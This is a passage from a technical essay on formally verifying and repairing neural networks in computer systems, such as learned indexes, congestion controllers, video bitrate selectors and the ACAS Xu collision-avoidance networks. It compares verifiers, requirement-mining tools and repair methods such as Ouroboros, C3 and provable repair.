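| Row-count estimator | 103,000 and 25 million | No fewer rows for a wider query | 16 | 0 | 4 |
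| Scheduler | 3,000 | Wait for unfinished jobs | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduler | 3,000 | No gain from larger requests | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Pensieve | 103,000 to 527,000 | Avoid the worst bitrate in good conditions and the best in bad ones | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Pensieve | 103,000 to 527,000 | No lower bitrate in better conditions | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Aurora | 1,500 and 4,100 | Do not slow down in good conditions or speed up in bad ones | 16 | 44 | 0 |
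| Aurora | 1,500 and 4,100 | React at least as positively to better conditions | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Aurora | 1,500 and 4,100 | Eventually speed up when conditions improve | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Marabou, the other verifier in the comparison, could not process many of the larger networks and timed out on all ten problems about larger requests to the scheduler.

The team had trained the index and the row-count estimator in a loop with a verifier, so it is unsurprising that neither showed violations. The team also retrained its versions of Aurora and Pensieve, so the violations found in those versions may not occur in the originals.

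The verifier never timed out on Aurora, whose requirements are among the most debatable, and averaged less than four seconds per problem. It had the most trouble with the larger row-count network, even though the rule about wider queries follows from logic. Proving that a network meets a requirement is therefore a separate difficulty from knowing that the requirement is the right one. Time-outs have also become less important since then. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN got a perfect score on index, row-count and bitrate networks.

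For Aurora and Pensieve, a quick proof may have little practical value. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared existing requirements with recordings of hand-written controllers at work. The requirements from the 2023 verification competition covered none of the recorded situations. The requirements from Eliyahu and colleagues, adapted to single decisions, covered at most 9%. The extreme conditions in which experts know the right action are evidently rare.

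### Aircraft that must not collide

Outside computing, the most thoroughly studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a huge table. Engineers then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the memory. Each network has 300 neurons and chooses among five pieces of advice: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or do nothing.

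The 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, set out ten requirements for these networks. One is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must output a turn command. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and requirement, with about two minutes allowed for each. They proved that the requirement held in 139 and found violations in the other 47.

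These requirements concern single decisions, but an aircraft can follow a series of individually reasonable orders into a collision. The underlying requirement is that the aircraft never come too close to each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested this requirement under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every order, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed.

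They rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid, so that the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. They then worked backwards from every state in which the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left. For each state, they computed where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, ran the networks there, and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the order that led to the collision. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's operating range. If an encounter from that distance could end in a collision, they made the grid finer until they found a collision in the original system too.

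Bak and Tran found such collisions, but they could prove that the rounded system was safe under stricter limits on the speed of the aircraft that receives the advice. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at the maximum speed of 1,200 feet per second, take about 25 seconds to meet, so even the shortest encounter involves some 25 decisions. whiRL's searches of Aurora's behaviour covered at most ten decisions. Bak and Tran could go further because the motion of the aircraft follows a few known equations and their method only has to run the networks, which can be of any size or design.

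ACAS Xu has an exact safety requirement, a known physical model and a table of intended answers, but the learned version still failed. The fault may have come from the training or from the table. Running the same analysis on the table would show which.

### Cameras and the missing definition of a pedestrian

A camera-based driving system must recognise pedestrians. Like the cat mentioned earlier, a pedestrian is hard to define by limits on pixel values, so engineers have no complete requirement to give a verifier.

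Researchers instead verify a narrower property, that the network keeps the known label of a particular photograph when the pixels change slightly. The 2026 competition included three road-sign networks with about 0.9 to 1.8 million weights and constants each. The benchmark used three photographs per network and five limits on how much each pixel could change, which gave 45 problems. The verifier α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of them and did not prove the property in any of the other nine.

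A much larger image classifier, with 138 million weights and constants, did better. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the classifier's requirements, some of which let every pixel value change. But such proofs cover only photographs close to one of the samples. Another benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves, but some of the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

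Engineers can sometimes state the requirement in terms of the scene instead of the pixels. Researchers did this for a network that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. They trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and an engineer can put meaningful limits on the position and heading. In the competition, nine verifiers settled all 60 problems about it. The proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that real images resemble them closely enough.

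Writing a pedestrian detector by hand would not solve this problem, because proving that it works would require the same missing definition.

### Learning the requirements from data

If experts can state only a few requirements, a program might find more in data. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) fits a decision tree to examples with known outcomes. Each path through the tree covers inputs whose features fall within certain ranges, and the typical outcomes for those inputs become the allowed outputs.

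One task was to predict the throughput of a mobile base station from its last four values, on a scale of ten levels. Experts wrote rules such as "after 0, 2, 4 and 6, expect 8". On new data, the experts' rules applied to 41% of the cases and were right in 90% of those. AutoSpec's rules applied to almost every case but were right in only 72%. A network that satisfied all of AutoSpec's rules would therefore have predicted the wrong level more than a quarter of the time. AutoSpec's rules were right in 99.96% of cases for detecting network intrusions, but in only 43% for choosing the direction of a radio beam.

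AutoSpec also issues a statistical guarantee for each rule. With N independent examples, the rule's true accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most this far below its measured accuracy:

√(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.55 percentage points. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because "accuracy" counts every example outside the box as correct. A rule that applies to one example in a thousand and is always wrong would have an accuracy of 99.9%. This helps explain how every rule for the radio beam could pass the accuracy check even though they were wrong more often than right. The formula also assumes that someone chose the rule before seeing the examples, but AutoSpec derives its rules from them.

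The approach is partly circular because Jin and colleagues used one dataset both to train a small network and to generate the requirements for it. The check was still useful, since it exposed cases in which the network predicted a sharp drop in throughput after a steady rise. But it can't reveal a condition that the dataset lacks, because neither the network nor the rules reflect it. The researchers acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce false rules, and that the guarantees may fail if real conditions differ from the data.

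### Copying the requirements from older algorithms

Chaudhary and colleagues take their requirements from hand-written algorithms that have been in use for years. Their tool, SpecTRA, divides the inputs into small cells and checks which actions two such algorithms took in each. If the two together used only some of the possible actions in a cell, SpecTRA allows only those actions there. It then merges neighbouring cells into larger boxes.

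For video, this produced 30 rules. One allows only the two lowest bitrates when the player has between four and five seconds of video stored and recent downloads have been slow. The smallest version of Pensieve satisfied 5 rules and broke 20, and the largest satisfied 1 and broke 28. The verifier ran out of time on the rest. Some of the violations look like real faults. In one, the player had only one four-second chunk left and the last download had been slow, but Pensieve chose the highest bitrate. The simple rule based on stored video would have chosen the lowest.

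The recorded decisions give a different impression. The table shows how often each controller obeyed the rules on test data, in situations where a rule applied:

| Controller | Type | Decisions that obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on stored video | hand-written, source of the rules | 100% |
| Model predictive control | hand-written, source of the rules | 87% |
| Pensieve, three versions | learned | 97–99% |
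| BBR | hand-written, source of the rules | 81% |
| CUBIC | hand-written, source of the rules | 79% |
| Aurora, three versions | learned | 100% |

Three of the four hand-written algorithms broke rules derived from their own behaviour, and broke them more often than the neural networks did. Model predictive control, which plans several chunks ahead, would also fail verification against these rules. Pensieve's failures in verification do not show that it is less reliable than the hand-written algorithms, because a verifier searches for the worst input in each box of inputs, while a recording shows only what happened.

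The result for Aurora means very little. BBR and CUBIC behaved so differently that SpecTRA found only one rule for congestion control: the sending rate must change, either up or down. Aurora's output is a decimal number that is hardly ever exactly zero, so it satisfies the rule almost automatically. Yet the verifier timed out on all three versions. If Aurora speeds up for some inputs in the box and slows down for others, its output must be exactly zero somewhere in between, because small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. That would violate the rule, but it would not matter to any user.

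These requirements are circular in another way. Engineers use neural networks to do better than the older algorithms, so the networks must sometimes act differently. When a network breaks a rule copied from BBR, the violation could be an improvement or a mistake. The rule may also preserve BBR's own faults, such as leaving a link almost idle when its probes go unnoticed. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore offer their rules as guidance, not strict requirements. The rules are most useful for finding decisions that an engineer should look at.

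### How much of the difficulty comes from learning

The best test is to ask what we would have to prove about hand-written code that did the same job. A correct B-tree finds every stored key because of how its comparisons work. A simple row-count estimator can divide a table into ranges, count the rows in each, and add up the counts for the ranges a query covers. A wider query adds more counts, none of them negative, so the total can't fall. In both cases, one general argument covers every key or query, and it still holds after the data change. Learning adds work because a neural network doing either job needs a separate check, and a new one after retraining.

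For congestion control and video, much of the difficulty comes from the task itself. There is no list of correct sending rates to check a controller against, whether it is a hand-written formula or a neural network. Requirements about results, such as using at least half of a link, are easier to agree on, but proving that either kind of controller meets them requires a model of the link, and the proof for a network must also model its neurons. For pedestrian detection, the lack of a precise definition of a pedestrian would prevent a complete proof even if the verifier could handle a network of any size.

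The common argument is therefore strongest for components with exact requirements, such as indexes and row-count estimators, because hand-written code can meet those requirements by design. But mistakes in these components are also often the easiest to contain. A local search corrects the index's errors, a backup filter catches the members that a learned Bloom filter misses, and a bad row-count estimate slows a query without changing its answer. Congestion control has no equally easy correction, because by the time a sender detects that its rate was wrong, the packets are already in the queue.

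## Can a network that fails verification be repaired?

When hand-written code breaks a requirement, an engineer can often change one line and work out which inputs the change affects. A weight in a neural network is harder to change safely, because it usually contributes to the output for many inputs.

Suppose the toy controller described earlier, whose output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.25, must not enlarge the window when both delays are at least 0.2. It breaks this requirement at (0.2, 0.2), where both neurons give 0 and the output is +0.25. A programmer could add an if-statement after the network that cancels any increase when both delays are at least 0.2 and leaves all other outputs unchanged. The simplest fix inside the network is to lower the constant from 0.25 to 0. This removes the violation because h₂ is never smaller than h₁, but it also means that no input gives a positive output. The sender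 could never enlarge its window, even on an idle link.

Fixes to code can have wide effects too. Doubling BBR's pacing rate changes how it behaves on every connection, and Copa's designer found that solving one test case often spoiled another. Still, an engineer can usually follow those effects through the code. Yang and colleagues go further, claiming that when a network fails verification, the only option is to train a new one.

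### Fine-tuning Sage on its failures

The most obvious alternative to retraining from scratch is fine-tuning, which continues training the existing network on new data. Hè and colleagues tried it on Sage, the learned congestion controller that ReGuard protects with human-readable rules. On a fast link that occasionally lost packets, Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR. Fine-tuning on difficult scenarios closed only part of this gap, and it reduced throughput on the ordinary benchmarks where Sage had done well.

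Retraining also widened the performance gap on normal traces for the other two controllers, by up to 24% for Pensieve and 81% for Park, depending on the method. In the worst case for Sage, the gap grew about fifteenfold, which would take it from 1.7% to roughly 25%.

Hè and colleagues attribute the damage to shared weights, because an update that makes Sage send more aggressively after a loss also changes what it does when nothing is wrong. That is probably part of the explanation, but the way they fine-tuned Sage may have made the damage worse. Sage learns offline from recordings, and the researchers used recordings of its own runs in the difficult scenarios. Those contain many slow recoveries and few fast ones, so Sage had little good behaviour to learn from. Recordings of BBR on the same links would have supplied some.

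The fine-tuning data also seem to have left out normal conditions. In one version, the researchers used difficult scenarios from a single search method, and in the other they combined five sets of scenarios, which did not include the normal traces. Training only on difficult scenarios does nothing to preserve a network's normal behaviour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that careless fine-tuning does harm, but weaker evidence that all fine-tuning does.

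### Retraining on counterexamples

Ouroboros keeps the original training data and adds the failures to it. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Run it on counterexamples from earlier rounds. If it still fails on them, go back to training without calling the verifier, which is expensive.
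3. Otherwise, run the verifier. If it proves every requirement, stop.
4. If not, collect several counterexamples from different parts of the input space, sample more inputs near them, and add all of these to the training data with correct answers.

In the learned index, the correct answer for a missing order is the position where it would be inserted. Suppose again that orders 5,000 and 5,020 are neighbours at positions 300 and 301, that the allowed error is 50, and that the network predicts position 400 for the missing order 5,007. This is a counterexample because the highest prediction allowed is 351. Order 5,007 would be inserted at position 301, so the loop adds the pair (5,007, 301) to the training data.

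When a network already meets almost all its requirements, Ouroboros freezes the early layers and trains only the later ones, rather than training an entirely new network.

Wei and colleagues tested the loop on five components: the index, the row-count estimator, the Bloom filter, a memory manager that predicts how long a program will need each piece of memory, and a version of LinnOS, the predictor of slow storage devices. They compared the loop with ordinary training and with a plain loop that feeds back counterexamples but lacks the extra sampling and the early check.

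| Component | Ordinary training (seconds) | Plain loop (seconds) | Ouroboros (seconds) | Test accuracy, ordinary network | Test accuracy, verified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 34 | 47 | 47 | not compared | not compared |
| Memory manager | 5 | 175 | 25 | 86.0% | 87.6% |
| Row-count estimator | 19 | 114 | 43 | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Storage predictor | 3 | 90 | 47 | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Bloom filter | 1 | over 600 | 474 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

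Ouroboros was 2.8 times as fast as the plain loop on average. It gave no speedup for the index, whose largest network passed verification after the first round of training. The Bloom filter benefited most from repair. The ordinary network wrongly accepted 56.2% of the items outside the set, while the verified one accepted 2.2%, below the limit of 2.5%. The plain loop had not finished the Bloom filter task after ten minutes.

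None of the verified networks lost more than a percentage point of ordinary accuracy, and two became more accurate. The storage predictor was required never to make a request look faster because the queue was longer. Wei and colleagues think this rule helped because it is true of real devices. A requirement that contradicts the data would presumably reduce accuracy.

They also tested the networks on the counterexamples. The ordinary networks got between 2% and 23% right, while three of the four verified networks got all of them right. The test favors the verified networks because it consists of inputs that earlier networks failed on and that the loop then used for training, so the proofs are better evidence than these scores.

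These are small networks, some of them simpler than the originals, and all five learn from examples with known answers, which Orca doesn't have. But Ouroboros can also use a counterexample whose right answer nobody knows. If the requirement is that f(x) must stay below 10 and the network outputs 20, training adds this penalty:

penalty = max(f(x) − 10, 0)

The penalty is 10 at first and disappears once the output is low enough. For Orca, the equivalent would be a penalty on any increase in the window at a recorded counterexample with high delay, which would not require knowing the best window. Wei and colleagues did not try this on a controller trained by rewards, so the option is available but untested.

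### When the loop never ends

Nothing guarantees that such a loop will finish. Tan, Zhu and Guo (2021) acknowledge this in *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems*, which describes an earlier version of Ouroboros. They trained an index for 190,000 keys, using a small network to choose among ten linear models. Each linear model predicted positions for part of the data. The allowed error started at 100 positions, and they raised a model's limit by 50 whenever it still failed verification after five retrainings.

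Six of the ten models passed on the first attempt. Three needed six retrainings and passed with a limit of 150. The last needed 13 retrainings and passed only with a limit of 200. These four never met the original requirement, and their retraining ended because the limit was raised. The keys were uniformly random, which the researchers had chosen as the easy case.

A loop can fail to end for several reasons:

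- The requirement may be impossible for a network of that size, or may contradict the training data. Tan and colleagues say their system cannot detect this and leave it to future work.
- Training usually minimises an average error. A few hundred counterexamples among 100,000 ordinary examples barely affect the average, so the network can keep getting them slightly wrong.
- Correcting the output at one point may move the violation to a point nearby. The requirement covers infinitely many inputs, and each round adds only finitely many.
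- A new round may undo the corrections of an earlier one, because the same weights serve both.
- The verifier may run out of time, in which case there is no counterexample to learn from.

The first of these is sometimes easy to rule out. A linear model with one input has only two parameters, a slope and a starting value. The index requirement sets an upper and a lower limit on the line at each key, so a linear programming solver can find a suitable line or prove that none exists, whereas thirteen rounds of retraining could do neither. No equally quick test exists for a network with hidden layers, so an engineer watching the loop fail can't tell whether to wait, use a larger network or change the requirement.

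### Putting the verifier inside training

Yang and colleagues' own system, C3, trains the learner with feedback from the verifier. The figures below come from the 2024 version, not the final one, *Canopy*. C3 rewards the learner with the same score that Yang and colleagues used to track Orca's training, which is the share of the computed output range that meets the requirement. The verifier recalculates this score from the current weights at every training step. A yes-or-no verdict would be a poor reward, because early in training the answer is nearly always no and the learner couldn't tell a near miss from a complete failure.

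If the bounds allow any change from −3 to +1 packets and the requirement is a change of at most 0, the permitted part, from −3 to 0, covers 3 of the 4 units, so the score is 0.75. A range entirely inside the target scores 1, which counts as a proof, and a range entirely outside scores 0. C3 averages the scores for the two delay requirements.

The learner's total reward combines this score with Orca's ordinary reward:

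(1 − λ)R + λR_verifier

Here R is the ordinary reward added up over a run, R_verifier is the total of the verifier's scores, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the verifier counts. The main experiments used λ = 0.25. At a single step with an ordinary reward of 0.80 and a verifier score of 0.75, the learner receives 0.7875. If it gives up some performance, so that the ordinary reward drops to 0.75 but the score rises to 1, it receives a higher total of 0.8125.

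A learner can improve its score by cutting the window harder in some cases without removing the violation in others. If the range widens from between −3 and +1 to between −9 and +1, the score rises from 0.75 to 0.9, although the worst possible increase is still one packet. The score also stays at 0 until the range reaches the target, so a range from 0.1 to 0.2 scores no better than a range from 5 to 6.

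C3 nevertheless earned many more certificates than Orca. As in the earlier test of Orca, the verifier checked 50 slices of the delay range at every decision:

| Requirement | Slices certified, Orca | Slices certified, C3 | Steps fully certified, Orca | Steps fully certified, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth after high delays | 24–44% | 54–69% | about 14–30% | 50–66% |
| No shrinking after low delays | 14–43% | 67–75% | about 10–39% | 62–71% |
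| Little reaction to a 5% error in delay | not compared here | up to 81% | under 5% | 44–70% |

These results come from two controllers, one trained for the delay requirements and the other for robustness. Yang and colleagues do not report a controller trained for both.

C3 did not reach full certification for any requirement, and even in the best case, 29% of the steps lacked a complete certificate. The paper's introduction promises a controller with a proof that it satisfies its properties, but the evaluation section states that complete satisfaction is improbable in practice because training seldom finds the best possible policy. As with Orca, loose bounds may explain some of the missing certificates.

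The effects on performance were mostly good. C3's 95th-percentile queueing delays were 7–38% lower than Orca's with short queues and 29–78% lower with long ones. With short queues, C3 also used 0.1% more of the link on synthetic traces and 5% more on real ones, and lost 18–30% fewer packets. On highly variable links with long queues, however, its utilisation was 7.5% lower. The rule against shrinking applies only once the queue has almost drained, so C3 was slow to use newly available capacity. With measurement noise, the robust controller lost at most 2% of its utilisation, while Orca lost up to 18%.

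Engineers can make a network follow its specification more closely by accepting lower throughput. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.5 cut delays by 32% and utilisation by 8.2%. At 0.75, delays were 42% lower and utilisation was 10.1% lower.

The number of slices used in training matters in a similar way. With one slice, the bounds were too loose to guide the learner, and 95th-percentile delays were 1.88 times those with five slices. Going from five slices to ten cut delays by another 27%, but also reduced utilisation somewhat. Each slice also slows training, because the verifier must compute bounds for it twice, once for each delay requirement. Orca trained at 29.6 epochs per second, compared with 17.7 with one slice, 6.2 with five and 3.4 with ten. The five-slice version used in the main experiments therefore trained at about a fifth of Orca's speed.

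C3 still trains a new controller instead of repairing the old one, which partly confirms the claim it was meant to overcome. But there is now a reason to expect the new controller to do better than the last one.

### Training through the bounds

C3 uses the verifier's score as a reward, which measures how good a policy is but doesn't show which weights loosened the bounds. Certified training can trace the bounds to individual weights because interval bounds, like the network, consist of sums and ReLUs. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would move the upper bound, then adjusts the weights accordingly. This favors networks that satisfy the specification and are easy to verify.

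Adding counterexamples to the training data can work better than training with a penalty based on the verifier's bounds. Wei and colleagues trained the same four-layer index network both ways, on 145,000 keys. They had a verified index after four hours with counterexamples, but training with the penalty had not succeeded after 24. They suggest that the extra data let them control how much of the training concerned the requirement, and that counterexamples are easy to find when a component has fewer than a dozen inputs. The second advantage would be smaller for Aurora, which has 30 inputs.

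For ACAS Xu, the aircraft system, researchers have trained networks that provably meet safety requirements without losing much accuracy. Their method splits the input space more finely during training wherever the bounds are too loose for a proof. The task is easier because the correct advice for each situation is known, whereas C3's training had to balance its requirements against a reward. In a thesis, Francobaldi notes that earlier methods of this kind have been limited to particular properties and network designs, and presents SMiLE, a framework for enforcing general properties on arbitrary networks.

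### Editing weights with a guarantee

An engineer can also change the weights without any training. In 2021, Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced provable repair. Their method takes a network, a set of inputs and limits on the outputs for those inputs. It finds the smallest change to one chosen layer that brings the outputs within the limits, or proves that no change to that layer will.

The toy controller is small enough to repair by hand. Suppose the window must not grow when both delays are at least 0.4. At (0.4, 0.4) the output is +0.05, which breaks the requirement. Write the output layer as a·h₁ − b·h₂ + c, where a and b are now 1 and c is 0.25. The repair has four steps:

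1. Divide the square of inputs wherever a neuron switches on or off. Here h₂ is always on, and h₁ switches on along the line d₁ + d₂ = 1, so there are two pieces.
2. List the corners of the pieces. Within each piece the output is a linear formula, so it is highest at a corner. The two pieces have six different corners between them.
3. Write the requirement at each corner as an inequality. At (0.4, 0.4), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.2, which gives c − 0.2b ≤ 0.
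4. Ask a linear programming solver for the smallest change to a, b and c that satisfies all six inequalities.

If the solver minimizes the total change, it lowers c from 0.25 to 0.2 and leaves the rest alone. The requirement then holds at the six corners, which proves it for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square.

The proof covers only the inputs inside the square. Lowering c reduces the output by 0.05 everywhere, so the window now grows more slowly on an idle link. At (0.45, 0.32), which the requirement does not cover, the output changes from +0.03 to −0.02, so the controller now shrinks a window it used to enlarge.

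Raising b from 1 to 1.25 would also have worked. This weight change is five times as large, but it has no effect where h₂ is 0, including on an idle link. It does make the response to the highest delays much stronger, lowering the output at (1, 1) from −0.75 to −1.25. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour it alters. An engineer can protect particular inputs by adding them to the list. If the output at (0, 0) must stay at 0.25, for example, c can't change and the solver has to adjust b.

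An earlier layer is harder to edit because changing its weights also moves the lines along which neurons switch, so the output is no longer a linear formula in the weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by running two copies of the network. The copy with the original weights determines which neurons are on, and the copy with the edited weights computes the values. This roughly doubles the computation. It can also make the output jump. Suppose the edit raises the constant in h₂ from −1 to −0.8. At the line where the original h₂ switches on, its edited value jumps from 0 to 0.2. Such a jump could be a new violation of a robustness requirement like Orca's.

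Later methods address some of these problems. Fu and Li's REASSURE, from 2022, adds a small patch network for each faulty linear piece, designed so that its effect fades quickly outside that piece. This comes close to adding an if-statement. A 2023 method by Tao and colleagues edits the weights but keeps the network's original structure, so nobody has to run two copies of the network.

The number of corners limits where the basic method can be used. Giving each of Aurora's 30 inputs a range makes a box with 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, and the neurons add more by dividing the box further. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired image classifiers and an ACAS Xu network on individual inputs, lines and two-dimensional slices of the input space. Tao and Thakur's later work replaces the corners with bounds that are linear in the weights. This suits larger boxes, but the method may miss a repair that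 exists if the bounds are loose.

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the side effects of repair as drawdown, the accuracy a network loses on inputs outside the repair, and found that the size of the loss depended on which layer they edited. Accuracy on single inputs isn't enough to judge a repaired controller, because a slightly different window changes the next measurements. An edit that looks harmless at each decision could still reduce throughput over a whole connection. Checking for this would require running the edited controller on ordinary links.

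### What happens to the old proofs

A certificate applies to only one set of weights, so repairing the network or routinely retraining it on fresh data invalidates the certificates for every requirement it met before. This is a practical problem because further training can break properties that a verifier has already proved, as Zangooei and colleagues saw with Pensieve.

Engineers don't always have to repeat the whole verification after retraining, because some proofs leave a margin. When both delays are at least 0.5, the toy controller's output is at most −0.25, h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 2. Suppose retraining changes the constant by up to 0.1 and each of the two output weights by up to 0.05. The output can then rise by at most 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25, so it stays at or below 0, as required. In a deep network, changes in early layers can grow as they pass through later ones,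 so this calculation soon gives limits too loose to use.

Incremental verification instead reuses the search from the old proof. When a branch-and-bound verifier completes a proof, it has a set of splits that made the proof succeed. IVAN, a 2023 tool by Ugare and colleagues, starts from those splits when it checks the updated network. On ACAS Xu networks, it was 3.8 times as fast as verifying from scratch, and on image classifiers it was 2.4 times as fast. But the verifier must still compute new bounds for every piece, because the old bounds apply to the old weights. If the update was large, the old splits may no longer help. If the updated network violates the requirement, incremental verification can only show this sooner, not repair the network.

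Ouroboros saves time by first checking the requirements that failed in the previous round. Its verifier returns to the others only once those pass, so failed rounds are shorter. The final network still needs a proof of every requirement.

Proofs about code also no longer apply when the code changes. But engineers can divide a program into functions with contracts, so changing one function leaves the proofs about the others intact as long as it still meets its contract. A network has no such internal divisions, but it can be one part of a larger proof. In Daggitt and colleagues' steering example, a retrained network would have to be checked against its contract again, but the argument about the car and the wind would still hold.

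### How much of the claim survives

Engineers can sometimes repair a network that fails verification instead of training a new one. Ouroboros repaired networks with exact requirements in under eight minutes each, with almost no loss of accuracy, and provable repair can correct a network without training it. But a network can keep failing, as did four of the ten models in the first Ouroboros experiment, which never met their original limit.

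The claim is best supported for controllers trained by rewards, the kind Yang and colleagues made it about. Fine-tuning damaged Sage, and C3 had to train a new controller, which still lacked a full certificate. However, nobody has shown that these controllers cannot be repaired. The Sage experiment apparently left normal conditions out of the fine-tuning data, and provable repair has mainly been tested on other kinds of network.

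A direct experiment would start with several trained copies of one controller, such as Aurora, because copies with equal rewards can fail in different ways. The researchers would choose a requirement that every copy breaks, and first confirm that some useful controller can satisfy it, perhaps a small decision tree. Each of these methods would then get the same computing budget:

- training from scratch with the original reward
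- fine-tuning on a mixture of normal and difficult conditions
- penalties at counterexamples
- a verifier's score in the reward
- a provable edit to one layer

For comparison, a group of engineers would fix a hand-written controller that breaks the same requirement.

The researchers would mainly measure whether a complete verifier can prove the requirement after the repair. They would also record how much each method reduced performance on normal links, how many previously proved requirements it broke, and how large a failure a new adversarial search could find. If the four targeted methods succeeded no more often than training from scratch, Yang and colleagues would be right about this kind of controller. If one of them usually worked but broke other requirements more often than the engineers' fixes did, the remaining disadvantage of networks would be the side effects of repair.
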